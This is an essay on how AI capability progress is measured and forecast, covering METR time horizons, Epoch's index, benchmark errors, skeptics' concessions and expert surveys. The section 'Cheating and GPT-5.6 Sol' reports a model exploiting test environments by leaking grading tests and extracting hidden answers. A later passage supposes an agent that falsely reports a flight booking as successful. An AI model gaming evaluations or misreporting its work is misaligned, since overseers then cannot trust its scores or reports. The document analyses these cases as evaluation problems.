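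Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, the best models crossed the flat stretch, so some of their apparent progress in those years required little gain in ability. Measuring from o1 avoids this problem. Lee puts o1's horizon at about 40 minutes. Fourteen months later, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, which is 4.2 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. Using the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 2.1 to 4.8 months. Fithian's correction therefore removes some of the growth of 2023 and 2024, but the later growth remains at least as impressive as it looks on METR's chart.

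### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR got three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

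METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end being more than five years of full-time work.

The answers differ so much because a handful of long tasks determine where the fitted curve falls below 50%, and each rule makes a different assumption about how the model would have done on them without cheating. The first rule assumes it would have failed, and the second assumes it would have succeeded. Discarding the attempts assumes the model did not cheat more on tasks it found hard, and it also left METR with no data for several of the most informative tasks. A better answer would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks.

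METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It used OpenAI's scores from other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That is a reasonable way to judge a single model, but it means GPT-5.6 Sol can't count as independent evidence for the trend. Cheating also affects comparisons between other models, because a model's horizon now depends partly on how often it cheats and how many of those attempts METR catches. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can also change the rate of cheating.

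### The update of November 2026

METR needed harder tasks, and some of its staff doubted it could make them in time. One wrote early in the year, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that the evaluation team might struggle to build software tasks long enough to measure the models due by December. Agents had already completed some very well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler.

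Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless extended the chart in their 20 November update. Newsroom America reports that they added tasks estimated to take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the headline figures, citing the technology news site The Information. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

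Both figures are second-hand, but they fit METR's earlier results. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 40 hours, a working week, by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. This is a weak check, since the interval for Opus 4.6 would allow anything from 17 to 220 hours by then. The doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the 89 and 131 days that METR calculated in January, so it gives no sign that growth sped up or slowed down much during 2026.

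METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed a doubling time of about seven months, not the four months Newsroom America reports. Four months is close to METR's later figure for models released since 2023. Comparing 3.6 months with four instead of seven misses most of the change.

The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. They failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which may be why models have improved faster at coding and mathematics. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the results. Nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for judgment, because there are only a few such tasks and no earlier series of results to compare them with.

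### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index does not depend on timing people at all. It starts from a large table of models and benchmarks in which most cells are empty, since no model has taken every test. The method, which Epoch researchers set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumes that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

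score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

The number a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link them. For example, if models 1 and 2 were tested on an old benchmark, and models 2 and 3 on a new one, model 2's results show how much harder the new benchmark is. This lets the index continue after any single benchmark saturates.

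Epoch's index uses an arbitrary scale, set by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch's estimate in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's recent figures, but they don't independently confirm them, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested. Still, errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans cannot explain the index's steady rise, because Epoch doesn't use those figures.

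The index combines many abilities into one number, so a model that improves greatly at coding and not at all at reading pictures looks like one that has improved moderately at both. Any flaws in the benchmarks in the table also affect the index. The newsletter writer thezvi notes that Epoch's recent reviews found severe issues in several common benchmarks.

### How long benchmarks last

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that the best score had gone from about 10% to 25% since the start of the year. Its hardest part, Tier 4, lasted 14 months. The best model solved about 5% of the problems when Epoch launched it in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

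The two scores come from different versions of FrontierMath. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But the errors explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of Tier 4 problems had been faulty and impossible to get right, a perfect solver could still have scored 58% on the old version.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions from over 100 fields. The best score rose from about 5% to 25% between January and October 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. That summer FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, checked the chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of them. These errors hardly matter while models score 25%, but at much higher scores a model can gain points only by giving the same wrong answers.

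The errors did more damage to SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in open-source software and checks the repairs with automatic tests. OpenAI selected its 500 problems in 2024 because an earlier version contained so many bad ones. The best models solved about a third of them at first and about 80% by the end of 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a perfectly competent programmer might have scored no more than about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Bad tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, and nobody can tell from a score alone how far the two effects cancel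 out.

Newer tests have not lasted much longer. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether AI can carry out cyberattacks, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every attempt that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Gradual improvement can produce a jump like this, because an attack with many steps fails if any one step fails. In a 50-step attack, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in 0.5% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in 61%.

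### Perplexity as a measure of progress

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of record and called on other developers to do the same. It showed how the perplexity of its base models had changed over time. A base model is one that has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts:

perplexity = 2^(average number of bits of surprise per token).

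The surprise at a token is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

*AI #197* reports that OpenAI suggests the measure could help people understand progress and "pace the frontier", which means coordinating how fast developers build more capable models. Perplexity has some advantages for this. It changes smoothly, it has no pass mark, and a model can't improve it by hacking a grading program. It would also help measure algorithmic efficiency. If developers published perplexity together with training compute, outsiders could see how much less compute each new model needed to predict the same text equally well.

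But perplexities are comparable only if developers use the same text and adjust for how each model splits it into tokens. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 10, and another splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 15, encoding the passage takes about 830 bits with the first model and 781 with the second. The second model therefore predicts the passage better despite its higher perplexity. Developers would also have to keep the text out of their training data, and outsiders would have to trust that they had.

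More seriously, perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after the base model is finished. Bengio and colleagues found that the advances of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs. A developer could hold its base model's perplexity constant for a year and still release much more capable systems. Perplexity measures pretraining progress better than any benchmark, but limiting it to slow AI progress would not restrict work done after pretraining, which is the fastest way to improve these systems.

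### What the corrections leave standing

The growth in task length is too large for the known errors to explain. Even measured from the top of METR's interval for GPT-4 (6.9 minutes) to the bottom of its interval for Opus 4.6 (5 hours), the horizon grew 43-fold in 35 months, doubling every six and a half months. Only an error that grows steadily with task length could account for most of that growth, and the reanalyses have not found one. Epoch's index has different weaknesses and has also risen, which makes such an error even less likely.

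The order of the models is also fairly secure when they were released a year or more apart, but often not when the gap is only a few months. For example, the intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap from 2.8 to 8 hours.

Statements about how much better one model is than another are harder to justify. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that they require an interval scale, on which every extra unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree on a thermometer is the same rise in temperature. No measure of AI capability is such a scale. Lewis accepts that a higher score is some evidence of a better model, but notes that on a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally could matter more than all later improvements. Fithian's flat stretch shows that the objection applies to METR's chart, because equal multiples of hours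 of human work are not equal steps in ability, even though hours are a natural unit.

For the same reason, a straight line on METR's chart does not establish that capability itself is growing exponentially, nor would a bend establish that its growth had sped up. Whether the horizon has been doubling faster since 2024 is a narrower question that does have an answer, but finding it would require many more tasks of a week or longer and timing skilled people on them. Paying several experts for a week's work on each of a hundred tasks would cost millions of dollars.

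## What prominent skeptics grant about AI progress

Most of the best-known skeptics accept that AI has improved quickly, though few accept what enthusiasts infer from it. Some also grant that the systems are useful, which is a larger concession because it concerns performance at work as well as on tests. Fewer admit that their own forecasts failed, and that admission bears mainly on how far to trust their next ones.

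### Fast progress

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has conceded more over time. According to interez's *Čaká ju koniec?*, he told The New Yorker in 2025 that the year's models scored much better on benchmarks than those of 2024, but that he heard few companies call them much more useful. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, published in February 2026, he attacked a viral essay as hype but agreed that coding systems had recently changed and that users could let them work more freely. In May, when METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm online, he called the model "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors" in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

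Marcus made his largest concession in November, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing". He added that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that the work depended on Lean, a programming language that checks proofs, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics written for Lean. Medicine and business have nothing similar. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which impressed everyone but generalised to very little.

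Marcus's objections have changed less than his concessions. In February, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accepted in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that language models score well on benchmarks and have solved some open mathematical problems, but denied that such performance amounts to general intelligence. In September, Marcus (2026) was still listing things that people can do and machines struggle with, such as not making things up, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*.

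Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grant fast progress more readily. In a guide to their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they reject the label "AI skeptics" and explain that they expect slow effects on society even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They told readers who had warmed to their view after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 that those readers might have misunderstood the view. They also credit an opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. He published forecasts for 2026 back in 2021, and they call the technical ones "eerily accurate". They think his forecasts of social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and report that he conceded this.

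François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmark to test whether a system can work out the rule behind a visual puzzle it has never seen. Language models did badly on it for years, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. Chollet announced the result for the ARC Prize and called it a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He said o3 was not AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles.

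Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, then helped test whether models earn such scores by reasoning as people do. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), she and her colleagues asked models to give both the answer and the rule they had used. Some models matched people's accuracy when they received the puzzles as text, but their rules relied on superficial shortcuts far more often than people's did. Mitchell thus accepts the scores but doubts that the models reach them by the kind of reasoning the puzzles were meant to require.

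Ramez Naam accepts a steady rise on Epoch's index and disputes that it has turned into an explosion.

Yann LeCun grants the least. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and he left Meta to build a different kind of AI at his startup, AMI. At a summit in July, he explained why he thinks language models are a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In Paris in September, he said that they are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). When Elon Musk said the Riemann proof showed that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun disputed that conclusion but not the proof. He replied that cars still cannot drive themselves everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk,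 AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

One of LeCun's claims now looks wrong. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports an earlier interview in which he granted that language models have a gigantic memory and can retrieve what is in it, but said that they do not invent new solutions. In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. It is hard to describe a run of answers to open problems as retrieval, even if one attributes the Riemann proof largely to Alpöge.

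### Useful systems

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and he was scathing about the AI agents of the time. In December, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that a "magnitude 9 earthquake" was rocking his profession, according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*. He had changed his mind about programming tools within two months, but that does not commit him to an earlier date for AGI. He has also said that the best models solve complex mathematical problems yet struggle with "some very dumb problems", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

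In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus also praises Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM" (large language model). But he presents it as vindicating his argument of 25 years that neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. When Claude Code's source code leaked, he found a component with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, and concluded that Anthropic had come round to his approach.

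The leak is weak evidence for that conclusion. Every large program contains conditional rules, including the software around earlier, much less capable models, so their presence does not show that they caused the improvement. Running an old and a new model inside the same version of Claude Code would help separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. Chollet similarly thought that o3 was probably searching through possible solutions instead of working as a plain language model. Both men could therefore acknowledge a big advance without changing their theory about language models. They may be right, but the theory becomes difficult to test if they reclassify each success as something else.

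Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects, but they think its usefulness depends on people and organisations changing how they work, so a better model is not automatically more useful.

### Failed predictions

Skeptics rarely say that they underestimated what AI could do. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist known for his books on algorithms, came close in March 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

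Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might fail financially. On 13 November 2026, as AI companies' share prices fell, he admitted in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected (Marcus, 2026). This was a mistake about investors, and he could have made it whether he was right or wrong about the technology.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every January since, which makes his errors easier to find. He predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on the next big thing in AI after deep learning. In 2024 he judged that this had happened on schedule, with large language models, and admitted that a year earlier he had thought the next big thing might be neurosymbolic AI. He still holds that when people see a machine do one thing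 well, they wrongly assume it has the general competence a person would need to do it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have said in advance that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems start to improve themselves. A conditional statement like this is more informative than a concession after the event, because readers can check it and the two cannot easily reinterpret it later.

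### The joint essay of November 2025

The essay that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with the *AI 2027* group grew out of a two-day workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* group and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. According to Asterisk, Carlini then brought the two groups together and wrote a first draft from conversations with them, and the others edited the draft until it represented their views.

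The essay's forecast that AI might saturate the leading developers' benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 is bolder than it sounds, because it means that a single AI system, not adapted to each test, would outscore the best human experts. The forecast also covers benchmarks with "AGI" in the name, including all three versions of Chollet's. AI has saturated recent benchmarks quickly, which is consistent with this forecast.

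They also agreed that they would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may choose a flight the customer dislikes but will not book a flight to London by accident. An AI agent might get lost in the website, fail to book anything and then report that it had succeeded. They attribute such failures to a long tail of errors, meaning that a system can do well on average but still sometimes do worse than any person would. The *AI 2027* group thinks these flaws will probably be fixed within ten years, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer.

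Part of this agreement is weak, because someone who gives an event a 20% chance and someone who gives it 80% can both agree that it is possible. The firmer forecasts are more informative. All the authors expected that strong AGI, meaning AI that learns and works on its own at least as well as top people, would probably not arrive before 2029. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. This second forecast already looks doubtful, at least for mathematics, because in October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-driven solutions to long-standing open questions. Whether these solutions refute the forecast depends on whether mathematics counts as science and how much human help "independently" allows.

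### Critics of the shared picture

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, reject the terms of the discussion. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "AI" is a marketing label for a collection of unrelated technologies, and they describe language models as machines that extrude synthetic text. If the technologies are unrelated, it makes little sense to ask how fast "AI" as a whole is improving.

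Bender and Hanna's case against benchmarks is older and more precise. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), which they wrote with Deborah Raji and others, argues that any benchmark is a finite set of particular tasks chosen by particular people, and cannot measure general ability however large it is. This is a serious objection to Epoch's index, which presents a single number as a measure of capability. It applies less to narrower findings. If models fix more software faults this year than last, they have got better at fixing that kind of fault, whatever the technology is called. The argument therefore limits what the descriptive claim can mean, but does not dispute that scores have risen.

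Other critics concentrate on METR's chart. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and the curve METR fits shows how much this matters. Rearranging it gives the task length at any success rate p:

task length = h × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1/b).

For Claude Opus 4.5, h is 4 hours 49 minutes and b is 0.58, which gives a 95% horizon of just under two minutes and a 99% horizon of about six seconds. Both figures extrapolate the curve well beyond the range METR's tasks can test, and a few faulty tasks would be enough to make them too low. Even so, Marcus is right that a five-hour horizon does not mean a company can give the model five-hour jobs without checking its work.

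Under this formula, requiring more reliability shortens the horizon but doesn't slow its growth, as long as b stays the same from one model to the next. The horizon at each success rate is then a fixed fraction of h, so all of them double at the same pace. Marcus himself observes that METR's 80% chart has the same general shape as the 50% chart. To challenge the growth, he would need evidence that b has been falling, so that horizons at higher success rates grew more slowly than the 50% horizon.

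The journalist Derek Thompson calls AI's technical progress "incredible", but he complains that the chart has become a meme that people read more precisely than it deserves.

In mathematics, the argument is now about what counts as a proof. Alpöge released no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that standard, Claude and Alpöge have not produced one. Few mathematicians doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that part of its appeal was the expectation that solving it would require new mathematics, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s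 most famous problem*. Nobody yet knows whether the code contains new mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede therefore have good reason to doubt the result's value to mathematicians, but not to doubt that AI can now help establish theorems that people could not.

### What the acknowledgments are worth as evidence

People usually give more weight to an admission that goes against the speaker's own position. One can express this as a ratio:

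weight = probability of the statement if the claim is true ÷ probability of the statement if the claim is false.

Suppose the head of an AI company has a 95% chance of saying that progress is fast if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Hearing the statement should multiply the odds that progress is fast by only about 1.2, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. If a skeptic has a 50% chance of saying the same thing if it is true and a 5% chance if it isn't, hearing it should multiply the odds by 10. These probabilities are invented, but the difference between the two multipliers is realistic.

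A skeptic's statement has this weight only if it goes against the skeptic's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor lose nothing by granting that capabilities are progressing fast, because their thesis does not depend on the pace. Marcus's praise of Claude Code supports his own research programme. His reaction to the Riemann proof is a better example, since he published it while arguing that AI companies were overvalued. Interests also matter when a skeptic refuses to concede a point. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, so his low opinion of them should count for somewhat less than the same opinion from someone with no commercial stake.

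A more serious problem is that the skeptics share their evidence. If three skeptics each had a weight of 10 and reached the same conclusion independently, their weights would multiply to 1,000. But if all three relied entirely on one chart that had a 10% chance of showing fast growth even if there had been none, their combined weight could not exceed 10. Adding a hundred more skeptics who relied on the same chart would not raise that limit.

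The dispute over Mythos Preview comes close to this case. Marcus answered the alarm about METR's chart by citing a graph by Naam that showed the model not far off the trend of Epoch's index. But Epoch had not published an official score for it. A reader of the newsletter by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, pointed out that outsiders' estimates placing Mythos on trend used the same data points from Anthropic as a rival estimate that it represented six months of progress in only 2.2 months. Naam's graph was probably among those estimates, in which case Marcus was relying on Anthropic's figures to answer alarm about Anthropic's own model. In the AI Reality Check podcast episode *Is AI About to “Eat Everything”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport responds to the chart and draws on Marcus's essay.

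Mistakes also spread when one person repeats another's claim. Marcus said the Riemann proof was 250,000 pages long, but that was Alpöge's figure, so their statements were not independent evidence of its length. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admitted the next day that the number was a joke and that the proof was really about 60,000 pages long.

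First-hand experience is more independent evidence. Knuth knew his problem was open because he was working on it, and Karpathy judged the coding agents by using them. The Riemann proof has a stronger check, because the organisation that develops Lean ran the code and declared "full confidence" in it. Readers therefore don't have to trust Anthropic that the proof is correct, although they still have to take Alpöge's word for how much of it was Claude's work.

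These cases are few, and people who tried the same tools and noticed no change had little reason to write about it. The cases all involve code or mathematics, where a user can find out fairly quickly whether the system was right. A lawyer or manager would need much longer to learn whether an AI system's advice was good. This is one reason to expect fewer skeptics in other professions to change their minds, even if the systems improve there too.

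## How AI researchers' forecasts have moved

Individual skeptics' changes of mind are few and hard to compare, so surveys that ask many researchers the same questions every few years are a better guide to whether the field as a whole has moved. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Between 2016 and 2024, its forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 19 years earlier, and 18 of those years came after 2022. AI has surprised many experts. Enthusiasts often cite the moving date as proof that it keeps doing so, but the best evidence comes from forecasts that people can now compare with events.

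### The four AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it drew them from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). For 2023 it added four venues, emailed about 20,000 people and offered each respondent $50, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It published the fourth and most recent round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

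| Fieldwork | Venues | Responses | Response rate | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | About 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Some accounts give 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey. AI Impacts first published 2059, then made small changes to its code and data cleaning that moved the result to 2060.

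*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says high-level machine intelligence exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question ends, "Think feasibility, not adoption." This demanding standard includes physical work and cost, so a researcher could expect AGI as Bengio and colleagues define it, which covers only cognitive tasks, well before 2042.

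The 50% date comes from an average of researchers' forecasts and is not a typical researcher's answer. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 10% by 2027, so the 50% date alone doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is.

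### Why full automation comes decades later

AI Impacts asked other respondents a different question, about "full automation of labor", which means that every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". If an occupation is just a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the forecast date for full automation was later by 104 years in the 2022 survey, 69 years in the 2023 survey and 56 years in the 2024 survey.

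AI Impacts assigned people to the two questions at random, so the gap between the answers doesn't require any individual to be inconsistent. In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should hold much the same views, and the gap must come from the questions.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the two questions got different answers, but they point out several differences between them. Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues undisturbed. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs. "Occupation" may also bring physical work to mind more readily than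 "task" does.

Respondents may also have been thinking of when firms would replace their workers, although the question told them not to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's wording. If specialists misread the question, busy respondents probably did too. In that case, some of the gap reflects how slowly researchers expect AI to spread through the economy, and the later date is only partly a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

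The statistical method adds to the uncertainty. Respondents who gave probabilities for set years usually gave them for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 2023 survey's date of 2116 was 93 years ahead, so for these respondents it depends on extending a curve far beyond the years they gave probabilities for.

Many respondents may not have thought through what their answers implied. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asks whether they really expect people to have AI that does everything better than they do and then barely use it for several generations, while the world stays normal and under control. AI Impacts could test how much each difference between the questions matters by varying one at a time, for instance by dropping the list of occupations for half the sample. Until it does, reports of what researchers expect should give both 2042 and 2098.

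Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' forecast date for full automation moved about 26 years later, while their date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed. Their forecasts have therefore not moved steadily earlier.

### How forecasts compare with events

Nobody knows yet whether 2042 is too early or too late, but the deadlines for some shorter-range forecasts have passed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier questions, and 80 experts on AI and other risks made forecasts, argued with each other and revised their forecasts.

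The institute checked the near-term forecasts in 2025. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance that models would score as high as they did, and the AI experts 21.4%. For an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups badly underestimated this progress, and the superforecasters did worse despite their better general record. The two errors are related, since anyone who underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics was likely to get both wrong. The institute also found no correlation between near-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk, so these results don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

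The AI Impacts surveys contain similar errors about mathematics. In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top journals within 22 years, and of solving long-standing problems such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward, within 27 years. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, three years after the survey. Even allowing for Alpöge's contribution, the 2050 forecast now looks much too late.

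Judging forecasters this way favors finding that they underestimated AI, because in 2026 a forecast that AI will be able to do a task in 2050 can only be proven too late. If AI takes longer than researchers expected on some other task, that will not be clear for years. Forecasts of benchmark scores on a fixed date are a fairer test, because the score can come out above or below the prediction.

Some forecasts from the 2016 survey have proved too late and others too early. Grace and her co-authors reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026 and a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022. ChatGPT could write such essays reasonably well in 2022, but when AI Impacts asked again in 2023, the aggregate forecast still put laundry folding in the future. Researchers have thus tended to underestimate AI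 in language and mathematics and to be too optimistic about at least some physical work.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. Many of its questions concern 2030 or 2040, so its record is still short. But in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

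Portfolio reports that the public expected less AI progress than the same experts did in 71% of forecasts. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. The heads of the leading AI companies expect far more progress than the median expert does.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports AGI forecasts that LEAP collected in April and May 2026. LEAP defined AGI as AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Experts put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 80%. Without that assumption, their 50% date would be later than 2050, at the 62.5th percentile of their conditional forecast. LEAP's date is therefore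 later than the AI Impacts date, even though LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work. Differences in wording and respondents can evidently outweigh several years of apparent movement in forecasts.

### Forecasts that moved later

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and revise them at any time, can pick up reversals that occasional surveys miss. At the start of 2025 its forecasters expected strong AGI in July 2031, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that publishes on AI. About a year later they expected it in November 2033. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had raised hopes that training on mathematics and code would also improve performance on messier work, but that mostly didn't happen during 2025. Much of the improvement had also come from giving models more time to think, and developers couldn't afford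 to keep increasing that time at the same rate. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also moved its dates later after revising its forecasting model.

Newer forecasts partly reverse the delay. Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026 put the first general AI system in October 2032, in what appears to be the same question. It put weakly general AI, an easier milestone that requires one system to pass a handful of language, mathematics and video-game tests, in August 2028. Soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, forecasters on the site had expected weakly general AI earlier, around 2026.

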